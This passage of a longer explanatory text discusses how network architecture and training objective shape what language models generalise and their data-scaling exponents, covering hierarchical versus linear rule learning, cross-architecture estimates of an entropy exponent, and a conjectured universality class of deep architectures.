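For "The dog that has eaten is barking", the hierarchical rule gives "Is the dog that has eaten barking?" and the linear rule gives "Has the dog that eaten is barking?" A researcher can train a network only on sentences for which both rules give the same question, then test it on sentences for which they give different ones.

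In 2020 Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen trained different recurrent networks on the same examples and found that seemingly minor choices, such as using an LSTM or a GRU, affected how the networks generalised. Only building the tree into the network's connections consistently favoured the hierarchical rule. In 2024 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers trained to predict every next token consistently learned the hierarchical rule, while those trained with several other objectives, such as producing an output sentence from an input sentence, often did not.

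Predicting every token may favour the hierarchical rule because the network also has to model the input sentences, whose structure gives extra evidence about the tree. Both rules fit all the question-answer pairs perfectly, so no statistic of those pairs could have predicted which rule the network would learn.

### Where different architectures agree

Some results barely depend on the network. In their 2026 paper on text, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ, the exponent for how context reduces uncertainty about the next token, from the losses of trained models, so they had to check that the estimate did not depend on the model. For TinyStories, they compared five kinds:

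- GPT-2-type transformers with a learned code for each position
- GPT-2-type transformers with rotary encoding
- LLaMA-type transformers
- Mamba
- an n-gram model, which has no neural network and predicts from counts of earlier strings

The losses of all five models approached the same curve at short context lengths. Estimates of γ lay between 0.31 and 0.34 across the model classes and fitting ranges. The WikiText comparison included only the two GPT-2-type transformers, which also agreed.

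This agreement is good evidence that the measurement works, but much weaker evidence that the architectures learn in the same way. Any model that is flexible enough and has enough data for a given context length will approach the conditional entropy of the text. The architectures can still differ greatly in how much data they need to do so.

This difference is consistent with the theory, because the exponent γ/(2β) applies only to learners that quickly make good use of the tokens within their prediction horizon. For slower learners, which probably include n-gram models, the exponent is δ, the speed at which they improve within the horizon. A learner with a δ of 0.1 would need 1,024 times as much data to halve its excess loss on TinyStories, compared with a predicted 42 times for fast learners.

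### A conjecture about classes of architectures

Cagnetta and colleagues borrow the idea of a universality class from physics to describe which learners should share an exponent. A fluid near its critical point and a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism can follow power laws with the same exponents, though the materials have little in common and their critical temperatures differ. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad class of deep architectures, possibly including state-space models such as Mamba and even convolutional networks, may share scaling exponents on any given dataset, though the constants in front of the power laws could differ substantially. Kernel methods and shallow networks would fall outside the class because they fail to learn even simple grammars.

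The constants would matter in practice. With an exponent of 0.185, an architecture whose excess loss is always 10% lower than another's does as well as the other would with about 1.8 times as much data. An architecture that needs only a hundredth of the data to reach the same loss has an excess loss lower by a factor of only 2.3 when both train on the same text. Small differences in loss can therefore correspond to large differences in data efficiency, even within one class.

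Nobody has yet tested the conjecture on the architectures where the result would be interesting. Cagnetta and colleagues measured learning-curve exponents on text only for transformers, and used Mamba and the n-gram model only to check γ. They acknowledge that their earlier result on grammars contradicts the broadest version of the conjecture. For the grammar with v = 16 and m = 4, transformers have the exponent of 1/2 that the formula predicts, but convolutional networks have an exponent of 1. If convolutional networks share the transformers' exponent on text, a network's class will depend on the data as well as on its architecture.

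A claim that some property of the data produces some behaviour is incomplete unless it specifies the networks it applies to. It is also useful to specify whether the claim describes a network's best run or its usual behaviour. Chan and colleagues wrote that they were "completely unable" to elicit in-context learning in recurrent models, based on 60 runs with two kinds of network. Lee and colleagues' claim that all their architectures can learn in context is about their best runs, and it has one exception on bursty data. The two claims are much closer than they sound, because both studies found that recurrent networks usually memorise when they can. Claims about scaling laws should specify the architecture, training objective and range of dataset sizes, since changing any of them could change the exponent.

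Researchers could test the universality conjecture by training convolutional networks and state-space models on growing portions of WikiText, with the settings tuned separately for each architecture and dataset size. The predicted exponent for this corpus is 0.141. If convolutional networks gained as much from shared weights on text as they do on regular trees, their exponent would be about 0.28, and halving the excess loss would take 12 times as much data instead of 140 times. A difference of that size would be visible despite the current measurement uncertainty.
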